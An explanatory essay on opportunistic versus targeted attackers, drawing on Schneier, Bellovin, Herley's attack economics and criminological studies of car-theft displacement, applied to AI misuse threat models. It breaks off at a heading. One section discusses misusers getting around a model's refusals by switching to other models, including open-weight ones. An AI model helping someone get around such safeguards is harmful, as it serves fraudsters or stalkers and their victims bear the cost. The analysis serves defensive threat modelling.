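# Opportunistic and Targeted Attackers in AI Misuse Threat Models

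## Two ways an attacker chooses a victim

Computer criminals choose their victims in two ways. Opportunistic attackers take whoever is easiest to exploit and move on when a victim resists, while targeted attackers choose a victim first and then look for a way in. Security researchers have used this distinction for at least twenty years to work out what a defence has to withstand. It also matters for AI misuse, because an AI model can help either kind of attacker, and a measure that stops one may do little to stop the other.

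Two break-ins from 2014 show the difference. Thieves stole card data from the networks of Home Depot, an American chain of home-improvement stores. In *Lessons from the Sony Hack*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) judged that they didn't much care about Home Depot. They wanted a big database of card numbers, and any large retailer would have done. The intruders who broke into Sony Pictures Entertainment later that year were after that company in particular. They published the film studio's emails, salary records and details of unreleased films, and after they threatened violence, Sony withdrew *The Interview*, a satire about North Korea's dictator. The FBI blamed North Korea. Schneier mentions another possible motive, hackers' hatred of Sony since 2005, when it put malicious software on its music CDs to prevent copying. Either motive would have led the attackers to choose Sony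 before they chose a method.

### What the two labels mean

*A Model for Opportunistic Network Exploits* (Collins, Gates and Kataria, 2006), a paper about computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, defines a targeted attacker as one who knows something about the target, or has an interest in it, before the attack begins. Its example is the intruder Clifford Stoll tracked in the 1980s, who went after specific machines to get protected American information for the Soviet Union. An opportunistic attacker distinguishes between targets only by how vulnerable they are, and wants to compromise as many as possible. Most attempts fail, so this attacker has to reach many machines and usually automates the work. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a million attempts will compromise a thousand machines.

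Gruen (2026), in *Differentiating Between a Targeted Intrusion and an Automated Opportunistic Scanning*, describes an opportunistic scan of a decoy web server. In January 2026 a single scanner sent Gruen's server nearly 1,000 requests in ten seconds. It tried hundreds of different file names, once each, in case the owner had left a backup or a copy of a database exposed. At least six other decoys around the world had detected the same campaign a day earlier. Gruen writes that a targeted attacker adapts and persists when a defence gets in the way, whereas a scanner like this one moves on to the next address.

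The labels "opportunistic" and "targeted" describe attacks rather than the people who carry them out. Collins and colleagues state that the same person may gather machines opportunistically and later use them in a targeted attack. For example, someone might take over thousands of badly protected home computers without caring whose they are, then have all of them flood one chosen website with traffic until it fails. "Opportunistic attacker" is therefore best read as "someone carrying out an opportunistic attack". Knowing that a person is a criminal or a spy isn't enough to tell which kind of attack is under way.

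The paper mostly defines the targeted attacker by how they choose a victim, but at one point it describes them as someone who relies on skill or inside knowledge to exploit a high-value target. That description mixes in ability, which is worth keeping separate from choice.

### Skill and focus

Schneier places attackers on two separate scales, skill (how capable they are) and focus (how intent they are on attacking a particular victim). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin had used the same two scales almost three years earlier in *Types of Attack* (2012).

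Most attacks are low in both skill and focus. People run common tools against thousands of networks, or send spam to millions of addresses and wait for someone to click. Schneier calls these attacks "the background radiation of the Internet". Bellovin calls them "joy hacks", the work of novices who try a tool on anyone within reach, and he thinks ordinary care will generally stop them.

An attacker who is more skilled but no more focused can use a zero-day, a flaw with no patch because the software's maker doesn't know about it. Schneier puts the break-ins at the retailer Target and the bank J.P. Morgan Chase in this category, and Bellovin adds many of the people who write new worms. A spammer who needs machines to send mail from will take any machine, even a slow one.

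The industry calls an attacker with high skill and high focus an advanced persistent threat. Intelligence agencies are the usual examples, but Schneier also includes private groups, such as the Anonymous hackers who attacked the security firm HBGary Federal. He puts the Sony intruders here too. The Sony case is good evidence of focus but much weaker evidence of skill, because Schneier himself calls Sony's security subpar, and weak defences don't require a brilliant attacker. Bellovin had already remarked that any high-end company that suffers a break-in wants to blame an advanced persistent threat.

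The remaining combination is low skill with high focus, which Schneier's essay does not discuss. Bellovin (2015), in *Thinking Security*, describes these attackers as not especially able, but says they research their victim in depth and tailor the attack accordingly. They may exploit physical closeness, and some are disgruntled insiders. In a later lecture, Bellovin named them "targetiers". His example is a man whose neighbours had called the police about his behaviour. He spent weeks cracking the password to their wireless network, then tried to frame them for several crimes, including distributing child pornography and threatening the Vice President. The details match a Minnesota case in which a federal court sentenced the attacker to 18 years in prison, according to CBS News' *Man gets 18 yrs for WiFi hack, child porn frame*. Bellovin argues that the family's defences were designed for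 opportunists. Their password may well have been strong enough to make a passing stranger try another house, but it could not withstand weeks of effort by someone targeting them.

Partners and relatives are far more common attackers than vengeful neighbours. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) points out that people close to a victim already have much of what a skilled outsider would have to steal. They know the answers to the security questions, can pick up the victim's phone, and may share the account. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), an 89-participant study of how abusive partners use technology, found that many of the attacks were unsophisticated by a security specialist's standards.

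Attackers with little skill can still do serious harm. Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar (2026), in *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things*, note public records of abusers who assaulted their partners through remotely connected insulin pumps. Such an abuser needs only the device's ordinary controls. Security research has mostly overlooked these attackers. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security that together anticipated 29 kinds of attacker but almost never a domestic abuser.

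Attackers also vary in how narrowly they focus on a victim. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the American standards agency NIST, has organisations score an adversary's capability and targeting on separate scales. At the bottom of the targeting scale, the adversary may have no particular victim in mind. One step up, the adversary picks a class of valuable organisations and takes targets of opportunity within it, like a gang that attacks only hospitals and chooses whichever is weakest. At the top, the adversary persistently pursues one organisation, through its employees, suppliers and partners if necessary. The scale is a flawed measure of focus because the higher scores also require careful reconnaissance, so a jealous husband who already knows everything he needs about his victim would score too low.

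### Relative and absolute security

An attacker's focus determines how much security a defender needs. Schneier argues that if Home Depot had protected its systems better, the thieves would have found an easier retailer. Home Depot needed relative security, which means being harder to attack than the alternatives. Sony's attackers wanted Sony in particular, so it would not have helped that other studios were worse protected. Sony needed absolute security, which means defences that those particular attackers could not overcome. Schneier thinks his profession is much better at providing relative security than absolute security, and he reports that the experts companies hire to stage a full-scale attack always get in.

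"Absolute" security here only has to be good enough to withstand the attacker's skill. Schneier allows that good security may completely stop people who aren't skilled enough, so a company can reasonably hope to keep out a determined but unskilled stranger. But many low-skill, high-focus attackers aren't strangers, and an ex-husband who knows the password can bypass the defence.

Bellovin assessed how well firewalls, which filter traffic between a private network and the Internet, protect against all four kinds of attacker. He concluded that they still provide a lot of protection against novices with old tools and some against skilled opportunists. They help little against unskilled but focused attackers, who are often already inside or physically close, and the most skilled attackers will find another way in. A year after the Sony break-in, Schneier (2015) was still complaining in *The Rise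 of Political Doxing* that most Internet security assumes an opportunist who will go for the weakest network.

Relative security also has a limit that the Home Depot case doesn't show. It works when the attacker has to choose, because robbing a retailer and selling the cards takes time and effort. The scanner that hit Gruen's decoy tries every address on its list, so an owner who has left a backup file exposed will lose it no matter how many less secure servers there are. When attacking one more victim takes almost no extra effort, even an ordinary owner needs absolute security. Fortunately, that is then easy to achieve, and in this case removing the file would be enough.

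### The second choice: which AI model

Four terms from AI risk management are needed before the distinction can carry over.

- A **threat model** is an account of who might cause harm and by what steps.
- An **evaluation** tests how well an AI model performs tasks that bear on a given harm, such as finding flaws in software. Developers usually run evaluations before they release a model.
- A **model safeguard** acts on requests and outputs. The developer may train the model to refuse, for example, or add a classifier, a separate program that blocks prohibited activity.
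- A **deployment control** governs who can use the model and how, through identity checks, account monitoring or a staged release.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers are too often vague about the attacker. Zhang proposes describing a potential attacker by six attributes, from technical sophistication to time horizon. None of the six covers how the attacker chooses a victim.

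Someone who misuses AI chooses a model as well as a victim, and can be flexible about one while fixed on the other. When a safeguard or control stops such a user, the obvious response is model substitution, which means trying another model that will do the task. NIST's guide has a broader term, "threat shifting", for adversaries changing some part of their plan to get around a defence. The term fits switching models about as well as it fits switching victims.

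Crossing the two choices gives four situations. The examples are invented.

| | Any capable model will do | Only one particular model will do |
|---|---|---|
| **Any victim will do** | A fraudster who wants money from anybody and uses whichever chatbot answers. A refusal leads to another model, and a wary victim leads to another victim. | A gang that will extort any company but needs a model able to find new software flaws, and only one model can. A block on that model stops the plan, at least for a time. A well-defended company only sends the gang to another company. |
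| **One particular victim** | A stalker who wants help tracking a former partner and doesn't care which model gives it. A refusal leads to another model, so much depends on protection around the victim. | A spy agency that wants one ministry's files and needs the most capable model to get them. It has no easy substitute for either, so it has reason to keep working on both the ministry's defences and the model's safeguards. |

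Home Depot benefits when it makes itself harder to rob than its competitors. When an AI developer makes its model harder to misuse than its competitors' models, its model is no longer used in the crime, but the fraudster's or stalker's intended victim may be no safer. In the left-hand column, a safeguard on one model mostly moves the misuse elsewhere, unless the other available models have comparable safeguards or finding one that can be misused is enough trouble to deter the user. In the right-hand column, a single developer's decision can matter a great deal.

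Few attackers are fixed on a particular model the way a stalker is fixed on a person. Usually they need it because nothing else they can get is good enough. How long that remains true depends largely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. After release, the developer can't monitor the model's use or withdraw it. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that estimate is right, a gang that depends on one company's model today might have a free substitute within a year, and would then move one column to the left with no change in its aims. Skill also matters, since a person who can't set up a downloaded model has fewer alternatives after a refusal.

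An attacker may also use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly catching people who appeared to use several models, and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that one of them was an actor whom Anthropic, a rival developer, had also flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such people may use different models at different stages of their work. These reports cover only the users a company detected, so they can't show how common the practice is. But they suggest that the columns of the table apply separately to each step of an operation. For example, almost any model can draft a convincing email, but perhaps only one can find the flaw that the email is meant to exploit.

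## When it pays to attack a particular victim

An attacker who studies each victim has to spend time on every one, while an attacker who sends everybody the same email does the work once. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) treats the two as competing businesses and asks when the first could make as much money as the second. Herley wanted to explain why only a small fraction of the nearly two billion Internet users seemed to come to harm in any year, even though they often neglected basic precautions. Herley's explanation is that most possible attacks on these users would lose the attacker money.

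### Two kinds of cost

Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from a condition that any business has to meet:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average includes failed attacks, so a method that works very well once in a thousand tries may still not be worth using. The cost includes finding the victim beforehand and turning a stolen password or file into money afterwards. A victim is viable if the attacker would gain more from them than the attack costs.

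Herley argues that online attacks have a cost. If spam were free to send, it would overwhelm all other traffic, and people receive far less of it than that.

What separates the two businesses is how their costs grow. Let C(N) be the total cost of attacking N people. In a scalable attack,

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

which means that attacking twice as many people costs far less than twice as much. Worms are scalable, and so is ordinary phishing, in which a fake message tricks people into giving up their passwords. In a non-scalable attack,

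C(N) ∝ N

so twice as many victims cost twice as much. Anything that takes a person's attention for each victim falls in this group, such as finding out where someone went to school in order to answer a security question. Herley points out that most types of attack are non-scalable, even though the attacks people see every day are nearly all scalable.

Herley calls anyone who makes non-scalable attacks a "targeted attacker", which conflates the effort spent on each target with commitment to a particular victim. A swindler who spends a week on each seemingly wealthy pensioner, and drops any who turn out to be poor, is not set on a particular victim and so is still an opportunistic attacker. "Selective attacker" is a clearer name for this swindler, and "mass attacker" for the rival who attacks everybody.

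### Matching the mass attacker

An attacker's revenue depends on three quantities. Reach, N, is the number of people attacked. Yield, Y, is the fraction of them who fall for it, and V is the average value the attacker extracts from each one who does. Revenue is therefore N·Y·V. Herley gives both attackers the same budget and asks when the selective attacker earns at least as much. With n for the non-scalable attack and s for the scalable one, that happens when

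Nₙ·Yₙ·Vₙ ≥ Nₛ·Yₛ·Vₛ

and dividing through gives

Yₙ/Yₛ ≥ (Nₛ/Nₙ) · (Vₛ/Vₙ)

The selective attacker reaches fewer people, so Nₛ/Nₙ is large. To make up for this, the attacker needs a higher yield, a higher value per victim, or both.

Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Suppose the campaign broke even, so it also cost $2,800. A selective attacker who spends an hour on each person, and values that hour at the American minimum wage of $7.25, can reach 386 people for the same money. The mass attacker's reach is about 907,000 times as large. If both take the same amount from each victim, the selective attacker needs a yield about 907,000 times as high to earn as much.

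The break-even assumption is rough. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes, puts the retail price of spam at $60 per million messages, or $21,000 for a campaign of this size, although spammers who run their own network of hijacked machines pay much less. A selective attacker with $21,000 could reach about 2,900 people, so the spam campaign would still reach more than 120,000 times as many.

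Personalising an attack raises its yield. In an experiment that Herley cites, a generic phishing email fooled 16% of recipients and a personalised one fooled 72%. This 4.5-fold improvement only reduces the selective attacker's deficit from 907,000-fold to about 200,000-fold.

However, this comparison understates the selective attacker's prospects. The 4.5-fold gain is measured against a generic email that fooled one person in six, whereas the spam campaign's yield was about 8 in 100 million, or 28 customers. To match that total, the selective attacker would need to win 28 customers out of 386 people, or about 7%. An hour spent on each person might well achieve that. Herley concedes that yields this low leave the possibility open, so the gap in reach doesn't by itself rule out non-scalable attacks.

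A selective attacker who does only as well as the mass attacker here earns the minimum wage, and Herley expects even that to shrink. Mass attackers flood the market with hijacked machines and stolen passwords, which drives prices down. They can make up for lower prices by sending more messages at almost no cost, but the selective attacker still has to spend an hour on each victim. Herley compares the selective attacker to a corner shop trying to undercut a chain.

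A mass attacker could profit from personalising emails only if it cost very little. The campaign earned about $8 per million emails. If personalising them multiplied that by 4.5, it would bring in an extra $28 per million, so it would have to cost less than that. No human could write a million personal emails for $28, so the work would have to be entirely automatic. This is why *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models could change this calculation.

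### Finding victims who are worth the effort

If competing on yield is a poor business, the selective attacker has to find victims who are worth more. Herley says this requires value to be both concentrated and visible. A few people must have far more to steal than the rest, because otherwise there's no reason to choose. Those people must also be identifiable, since an attacker who can't tell who they are can do no better than pick at random.

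*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* states that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a few enormous fortunes pull up the average, but the share is probably nearer one in ten. Florêncio and Herley (2013) report in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that the richest 1% and the poorest 90% of Americans each control about a third of the country's wealth. The 9% in between must have the remaining third, or almost four times the national average per person. At either figure, a selective attacker looking for above-average wealth would leave most people alone. Herley told a 2010 workshop that "most users never see most attacks," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

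The richest people in the world are easy to identify, but attacking one pays only if the attacker can get the money out. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two thefts, so Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits this kind of crime.

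This part of the argument is weaker than it used to be, because ransomware attackers don't need to find anything that a third party would buy. They lock up a victim's files and demand payment for their return. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* notes that practically everyone wants their data back. Criminals have less reason to be selective when they can make money from almost anybody.

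### Telling viable victims from the rest

A selective attacker has to decide whom to attack before knowing who will pay. Herley treats this as a classification problem, like a medical screening test. Let d be the density of viable victims, or their share of the population. The attacker looks at visible traits, such as address or occupation, and attacks the people who seem promising. The true-positive rate, tp, is the fraction of viable victims the attacker attacks, and the false-positive rate, fp, is the fraction of everyone else the attacker attacks.

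In a population of N people, the attacker makes d·tp·N attacks on viable victims and (1 − d)·fp·N attacks on people who will yield nothing. Suppose that at least a fraction T of all attacks must succeed for the business to survive. When d and T are both small, this requires

tp/fp ≥ T/d

In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs 1 success in every 20 attacks, so T/d is 0.05/0.0001, or 500. Any sign the attacker relies on must be about 500 times as common among viable victims as among other people (526 times without the approximation). A city of a million people would have 100 viable victims, and an attacker who found 50 of them could attack at most 950 of the other 999,900 residents without falling below the required success rate.

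That is a demanding test. Herley puts the equivalent ratio at about 14.5 for mammograms and about 8 for diagnosing appendicitis, even after decades of work and millions of examples.

Another of Herley's examples overstates the difficulty. Suppose that a set of signs gives the attacker a 90% chance of having found a viable victim when 1% of people are viable. Herley calculates that the same signs would give only a 0.09% chance if the density were 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The correct answer is about 0.9%, as Bayes' theorem shows when written in terms of odds:

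- At a density of 1%, the odds that a random person is viable are 1 to 99. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so the signs must multiply the odds by 9 × 99 = 891.
- At a density of 0.00001, the odds start at 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 891 gives odds of 891 to 99,999.
- The probability is therefore 891/(891 + 99,999), or about 0.88%.

Herley's shortcut, which treats the probability as proportional to the density, is accurate only when the probability is small. It fails at 90%, where it implies that a density 1,000 times lower reduces the probability to 0.09%. The error also appears in the magazine version, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Correcting it raises the estimate of the attacker's chances from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 113. An attacker who needs 1 success in 20 still can't use these signs, but one whose successes bring in several hundred times the cost of an attack could profit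 from them.

Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that an attacker may need 1 success in 20, even if one success can pay for hundreds of failures, because the attacker may run out of money first. Suppose that each attack costs $20 and 1 in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim. After 1,000 attempts, which cost $20,000, the chance of having found no victim is still 37%. During a run of failures, the attacker also has no good way to tell whether the plan is bad or just unlucky.

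### How many viable victims escape

The 2012 paper also works out how many viable victims an attacker with plenty of money would leave alone. Let G now be the net gain from attacking a viable victim, and C the loss from attacking anyone else. The expected return is

E{R} = (d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C) · N

Attacking everybody means setting tp and fp to 1, and it makes a profit only if

d > C/(G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, a successful attack has to bring in more than 99 times what a failed one costs. When that cost, C, is close to zero, as it is for sending spam, attacking is profitable at almost any density of viable people.

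Otherwise the attacker should rank people by how promising they look and work down the list. The people near the top are nearly sure things, but each further step brings in more false positives for every viable victim. The most profitable place to stop is where another step would cost as much in wasted attacks as it would bring in. In terms of the two rates, that is where

dtp/dfp = ((1 − d)/d) · (C/G)

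The left-hand side is how many percentage points of viable victims the attacker gains for each extra percentage point of non-viable people attacked. As viable victims become rarer, the right-hand side grows, so the attacker has to stop sooner.

Herley assumes that the attacker's scores follow bell curves, with a higher average for viable victims. Suppose 2,000 of 200 million people are viable, and a successful attack earns 100 times what a failed one costs. An attacker who can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time, when shown one of each, would do best to attack only about 4 of the 2,000 viable victims. With 95% accuracy the number rises to about 70, and with 99% to about 640. Even the most accurate of these attackers leaves about two-thirds of the viable victims alone, because they are too hard to distinguish from everyone else.

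The number of people an attacker can profitably exploit therefore falls faster than the density of viable victims. In one of Herley's examples, density drops from 1 in 10 people to 1 in 100, and the number profitably exploited falls 24-fold. The attacker also exploits fewer people when they are vulnerable in different ways. Herley starts with a single weakness that lets the attacker exploit 34% of viable victims. When the same victims are divided among 20 weaknesses, each requiring its own attack, the attacker exploits only 2% of them.

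All these figures depend on the bell curves, and real attackers may have better or worse information. But a selective attacker can't easily improve their information, because learning to recognise viable victims takes many examples, perhaps hundreds. Where viable victims are rare, the attacker can't find enough examples without already being able to recognise them.

### Getting victims to select themselves

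Attackers can get around this problem by having victims identify themselves. In the scam in Herley's title, an email promises a share of a fortune, usually stuck in West Africa, and the scammer then talks anyone who replies into sending money. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and a further 34% named another West African country, even though many people know this as the Nigerian scam.

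In Herley's explanation, emailing one more person costs the scammer almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. Most people who reply will realise what is happening before they pay, which makes them expensive false positives. A ridiculous story discourages these people from replying and leaves the scammer with the most gullible. A more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but Herley expects that the extra correspondence would cost more than it brought in.

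The explanation fits the emails, but Herley did not test it by comparing the profits from believable and unbelievable ones. Scammers might also copy one another's wording without knowing why it works. The example still shows that an attack can be scalable at one stage and non-scalable at the next. It also suggests that if correspondence took little effort, scammers would have less reason to put off sceptical people and could use a more plausible story.

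Defenders can also exploit the scammer's costs. Some volunteers already reply to scam emails to waste the sender's time. Herley suggests creating plausible but worthless targets on a larger scale, such as phantom bank accounts. Each one lowers the density of viable victims, and when that density is already low, a small reduction can greatly reduce the attacker's profits.

### Why many weak links never break

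A common saying in security is that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) argues that if this were true for ordinary Internet users, they would suffer far more harm than they do. It cites a survey in which 90% of people shared a password across accounts, alongside estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. There are also too few attackers to exploit every user's weakest link. If there were two million attackers for two billion users, each would have to find and exploit the weakest link of a thousand people.

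An attacker who goes after a crowd has to choose a method that pays across the whole crowd. Florêncio and Herley write the expected profit from method k as

U(k) = (1 − Pr{SP}) · Σᵢ Pr{eᵢ(k)}·Gᵢ − C(N,k)

Here eᵢ(k) is the effort that person i puts into resisting the method, Pr{eᵢ(k)} is the chance that they fall for it anyway, and Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from them. Pr{SP} is the chance that a service provider, such as the victim's bank, stops the fraud. The sum runs over everyone attacked. If enough people take a precaution, the total falls below the cost C(N,k) and nobody uses the method, which also protects people who didn't take the precaution. Economists call this free riding, and call a defence that depends on everyone's combined precautions a sum-of-effort defence.

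Suppose, for example, that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. Multiplying these gives one vulnerable account per million people. The method is so simple that 100 attackers may try it, and they would all get into the same accounts and share the proceeds. If each account holds $100, each attacker would earn on average a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

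The percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three habits are unrelated. Someone who posts their dog's name online may also be more likely to use it as a password, which would make the attack more profitable. Florêncio and Herley claim that attacking a crowd through a weakness pays only if the weakness is common and easy to exploit automatically. They don't recommend using a dog's name as a password.

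This adds to Schneier's idea of relative security, in which thieves move on to an easier retailer. A person can have worse security than everyone else and still escape attack if too few others share their weakness to make exploiting it worthwhile.

None of this protects someone whom an attacker has already chosen. With only one victim in the sum, other people's precautions no longer matter. The attacker can choose whichever method offers the best chance of success for the money and effort it takes. As Florêncio and Herley acknowledge, that method targets the victim's weakest link, so such a person can't neglect any defence. An ex-partner who knows the victim's dog, for example, could easily guess a password based on its name, even if that password is safe from criminals attacking millions of strangers.

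### Attackers who don't want money

The model covers attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as advanced persistent threats and anyone who values a victim's assets above their sale price. Spies, stalkers and ideologues therefore fall outside the model, as do most targeted attackers.

The model's predictions would still fail if G were replaced with the satisfaction a stalker gets from an attack, because the costs that restrain a thief mostly disappear. The stalker already knows who the victim is, so there is no classification problem, and doesn't need a money mule, since reading the victim's messages may be the whole aim. An intelligence agency may have to search for the right official to attack, but it can keep paying for failures long after a criminal would have run out of money. An ideologue who wants to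 damage any company in an industry has some freedom to choose an easy victim, but doesn't have to turn the damage into cash.

Herley discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone after his bank accounts, but Herley thinks they would almost certainly have struggled to make money from what they had. An attacker looking for profit would have had little reason to spend those hours on him. Herley leaves open which kinds of people and organisations are most at risk from attackers with other motives.

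## Target choice and displacement in criminology

Herley's model predicts which victims an attacker should choose, but it is less useful for predicting what the attacker does after a victim resists. Criminologists have studied both questions in physical crime, by asking burglars how they choose a house and by measuring how thefts of other cars changed when some cars became harder to steal. A blocked offender may give up or may move to another victim, place, time or method, which criminologists call displacement.

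### How offenders come across targets

In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which explains crime by people's everyday activities. A theft needs a motivated offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian, meaning anyone whose presence would prevent it, such as a neighbour. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of people willing to commit it stays the same. Cohen and Felson argued that this happened in the United States after the Second World War. More women went out to work, which left more homes empty during the day, and the goods inside became easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970.

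In Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke's rational choice account, from the 1980s, an offender weighs the likely reward against the effort and the risk of being caught, usually in a hurry and with poor information. Each type of crime has what they call choice-structuring properties, such as the skill it takes, the money it brings in and the danger involved. An offender who is blocked from one crime will switch only to another with a similar mix of these properties. A teenager who can't start a car to go joyriding might take a motorcycle, but is unlikely to take up cheque fraud.

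The two accounts complement each other. Routine activities determine which targets an offender comes across, and the rational choice account describes how the offender chooses among them.

### Opportunists, searchers and planners

For a 1984 study, Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed imprisoned burglars in Britain and divided them by how they chose a house. Opportunists saw an easy chance, such as an open garage, and took it immediately. Searchers went looking for a suitable house, and planners picked one well in advance. Only 7% of 117 burglars were opportunists, which surprised Bennett and Wright.

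Bennett and Wright's categories measure preparation, so the 93% figure doesn't mean that 93% were targeted attackers. A planner who picks a house a week ahead because it is secluded and looks expensive doesn't care who owns it. Maguire (1988), in *Searchers and Opportunists*, used the same three categories and described burglars as differing in planning, organisation, skill and determination, although nearly all wanted money.

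Prison interviews may also overstate how much burglars plan. When researchers took active burglars in the United States back to the scenes of their past crimes, the burglars often turned out to have prepared less carefully than they had earlier claimed. More than three-quarters of the reconstructed burglaries had exploited an opportunity. This share is higher than Bennett and Wright's 7% partly because the US study counted searchers as opportunists. One man chose his target opportunistically but still planned the burglary. He noticed a secluded house with an unlocked garage while driving around, decided it was too big to rob alone, and returned a week later with three others.

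Burglars seem to care more about being caught than about locks. Bennett (1989), in *Burglars' Choice of Targets*, drew on interviews with 128 imprisoned burglars and 40 offenders on probation, and showed both groups videotapes of houses. Signs that somebody was at home, or that neighbours could see the house, influenced them most, while the likely reward and the difficulty of getting in mattered less. These are again burglars' own accounts, so they are weaker evidence than a count of what thieves stole.

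### Locks on new cars or on every car

Car theft provides such counts because countries introduced steering-column locks in different ways. These locks stop a thief from steering a parked car. West Germany required anti-theft devices on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and by the middle of 1962 on those already in use. British manufacturers agreed to fit locks only to new cars, starting in 1970.

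Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980), in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, sampled the last 20 cars recorded as stolen in 1969, and the last 20 in 1973, at each of London's 23 main divisional police stations. New cars' share of these thefts fell from 20.9% to 5.1%. However, Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, reports that older cars' risk of theft nearly doubled, and that vehicle thefts nationally were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969.

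Thieves had apparently moved to the older cars, but the figures don't show how many did. Manufacturers introduced the locks because vehicle theft was already rising in the 1960s, so thieves would have taken some of those older cars anyway. In 1973 only 37% of London's cars had a lock, so thieves still had plenty of cars without one to choose from.

In West Germany, motor vehicle thefts fell by 20% between 1960 and 1963, and the rate per registered vehicle kept falling for several more years. Researchers once believed car thefts had fallen by 63%, but Webb explains that this compared a figure that included motorcycles with one that left them out. Nobody knows how far theft of cars alone fell at first, because separate figures begin only in 1963. Those figures show the rate for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles declining through the 1970s.

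German thieves did take far more mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70% of vehicle thefts by 1980. That could be displacement, since the law exempted the slowest mopeds, which were very common. But the locks may also have worked badly on two-wheelers, which a thief can lift or wheel away. When West Germany began enforcing helmet laws in the 1980s, motorcycle theft fell sharply and thieves did not go back to cars. Webb thinks this supports the idea that protecting every car at once had ended a culture of car theft among young people, in which case some would-be thieves never learned how to steal a car.

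The locks worked best against casual thieves. Police in Britain eventually recover most stolen cars, because the thieves take them for a ride and abandon them. From the late 1970s, a growing share were never recovered, which suggests a larger role for professionals who resell cars or strip them for parts, though some of the missing cars were reported stolen by owners defrauding their insurers.

### Immobilisers and two kinds of car thief

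The electronic immobiliser, which became common in the 1990s, prevents an engine from starting without a coded key. Brown's *Reviewing the effectiveness of electronic vehicle immobilisation* covers 16 studies from four countries, and 15 of the studies found that immobilisers reduced theft. Most found larger reductions in temporary theft than in permanent theft.

Many of these studies compare cars that differ in other ways. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* (Brown, 2013) reproduces Australian figures for 2000 that show 29.0 thefts per 10,000 cars with an immobiliser that met the national standard and 47.8 per 10,000 cars with none. Cars with a non-standard immobiliser had the highest rate, 52.8. Either those devices were useless or owners had fitted them because their cars were already attractive to thieves.

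A European rule allowed a better comparison because it required an immobiliser in every new car sold in the European Union from October 1998, however attractive the car was to thieves. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) followed 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and compared cars made before and after the device became standard, controlling for model, age and calendar year. They report that immobilisers reduced theft of the cars that had them by 72% and that theft of older cars rose by 26%, for a net reduction of 46%.

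Those percentages need correcting because the model measures changes in the logarithm of the theft rate. On that scale, an estimate of −0.72 means a fall of about 51%, since e^−0.72 ≈ 0.49. This is consistent with the raw figures: thieves took 1.87 of every 1,000 cars with a standard immobiliser each year and 3.89 of every 1,000 without one. The same conversion changes the 26% rise for older cars to 30%, and the 46% fall to 37%.

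The 37% is also not the fall in car theft as a whole. It compares protected cars with what cars faced before any displacement began. The effect on the total depends on the share of cars with the device, p. If all cars were equally at risk beforehand, the total changes by roughly

−37%·p + 30%·(1 − p)

Theft falls by only about 4% when half of all cars have immobilisers, but by about 30% when nine in ten have them. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because the displacement estimate is imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from almost no extra theft of older cars to an increase of two-thirds, and the size of the effect probably changes as protected cars spread.

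Other countries show a similar pattern. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a report for the British Home Office, compared places where immobilisers spread at different speeds. According to a summary by Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, immobilisers had little effect at first because thieves switched to older cars, but theft dropped sharply once most cars had them.

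The Dutch results also indirectly distinguish the two kinds of thief. Converted in the same way, the reduction was about 50% for the two cheapest classes of car, which joyriders tend to take, and only about 15% for executive cars, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Professionals had other methods, such as stealing the key from the owner's home or a restaurant coat rack, or removing the whole car on a flatbed truck. They took about ten years to find a way to reprogram the car's electronics, and the average protection held up throughout the study. Car thieves did not visibly turn to motorcycles either, since motorcycle theft in the Netherlands was falling.

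### Trackers that thieves can't see

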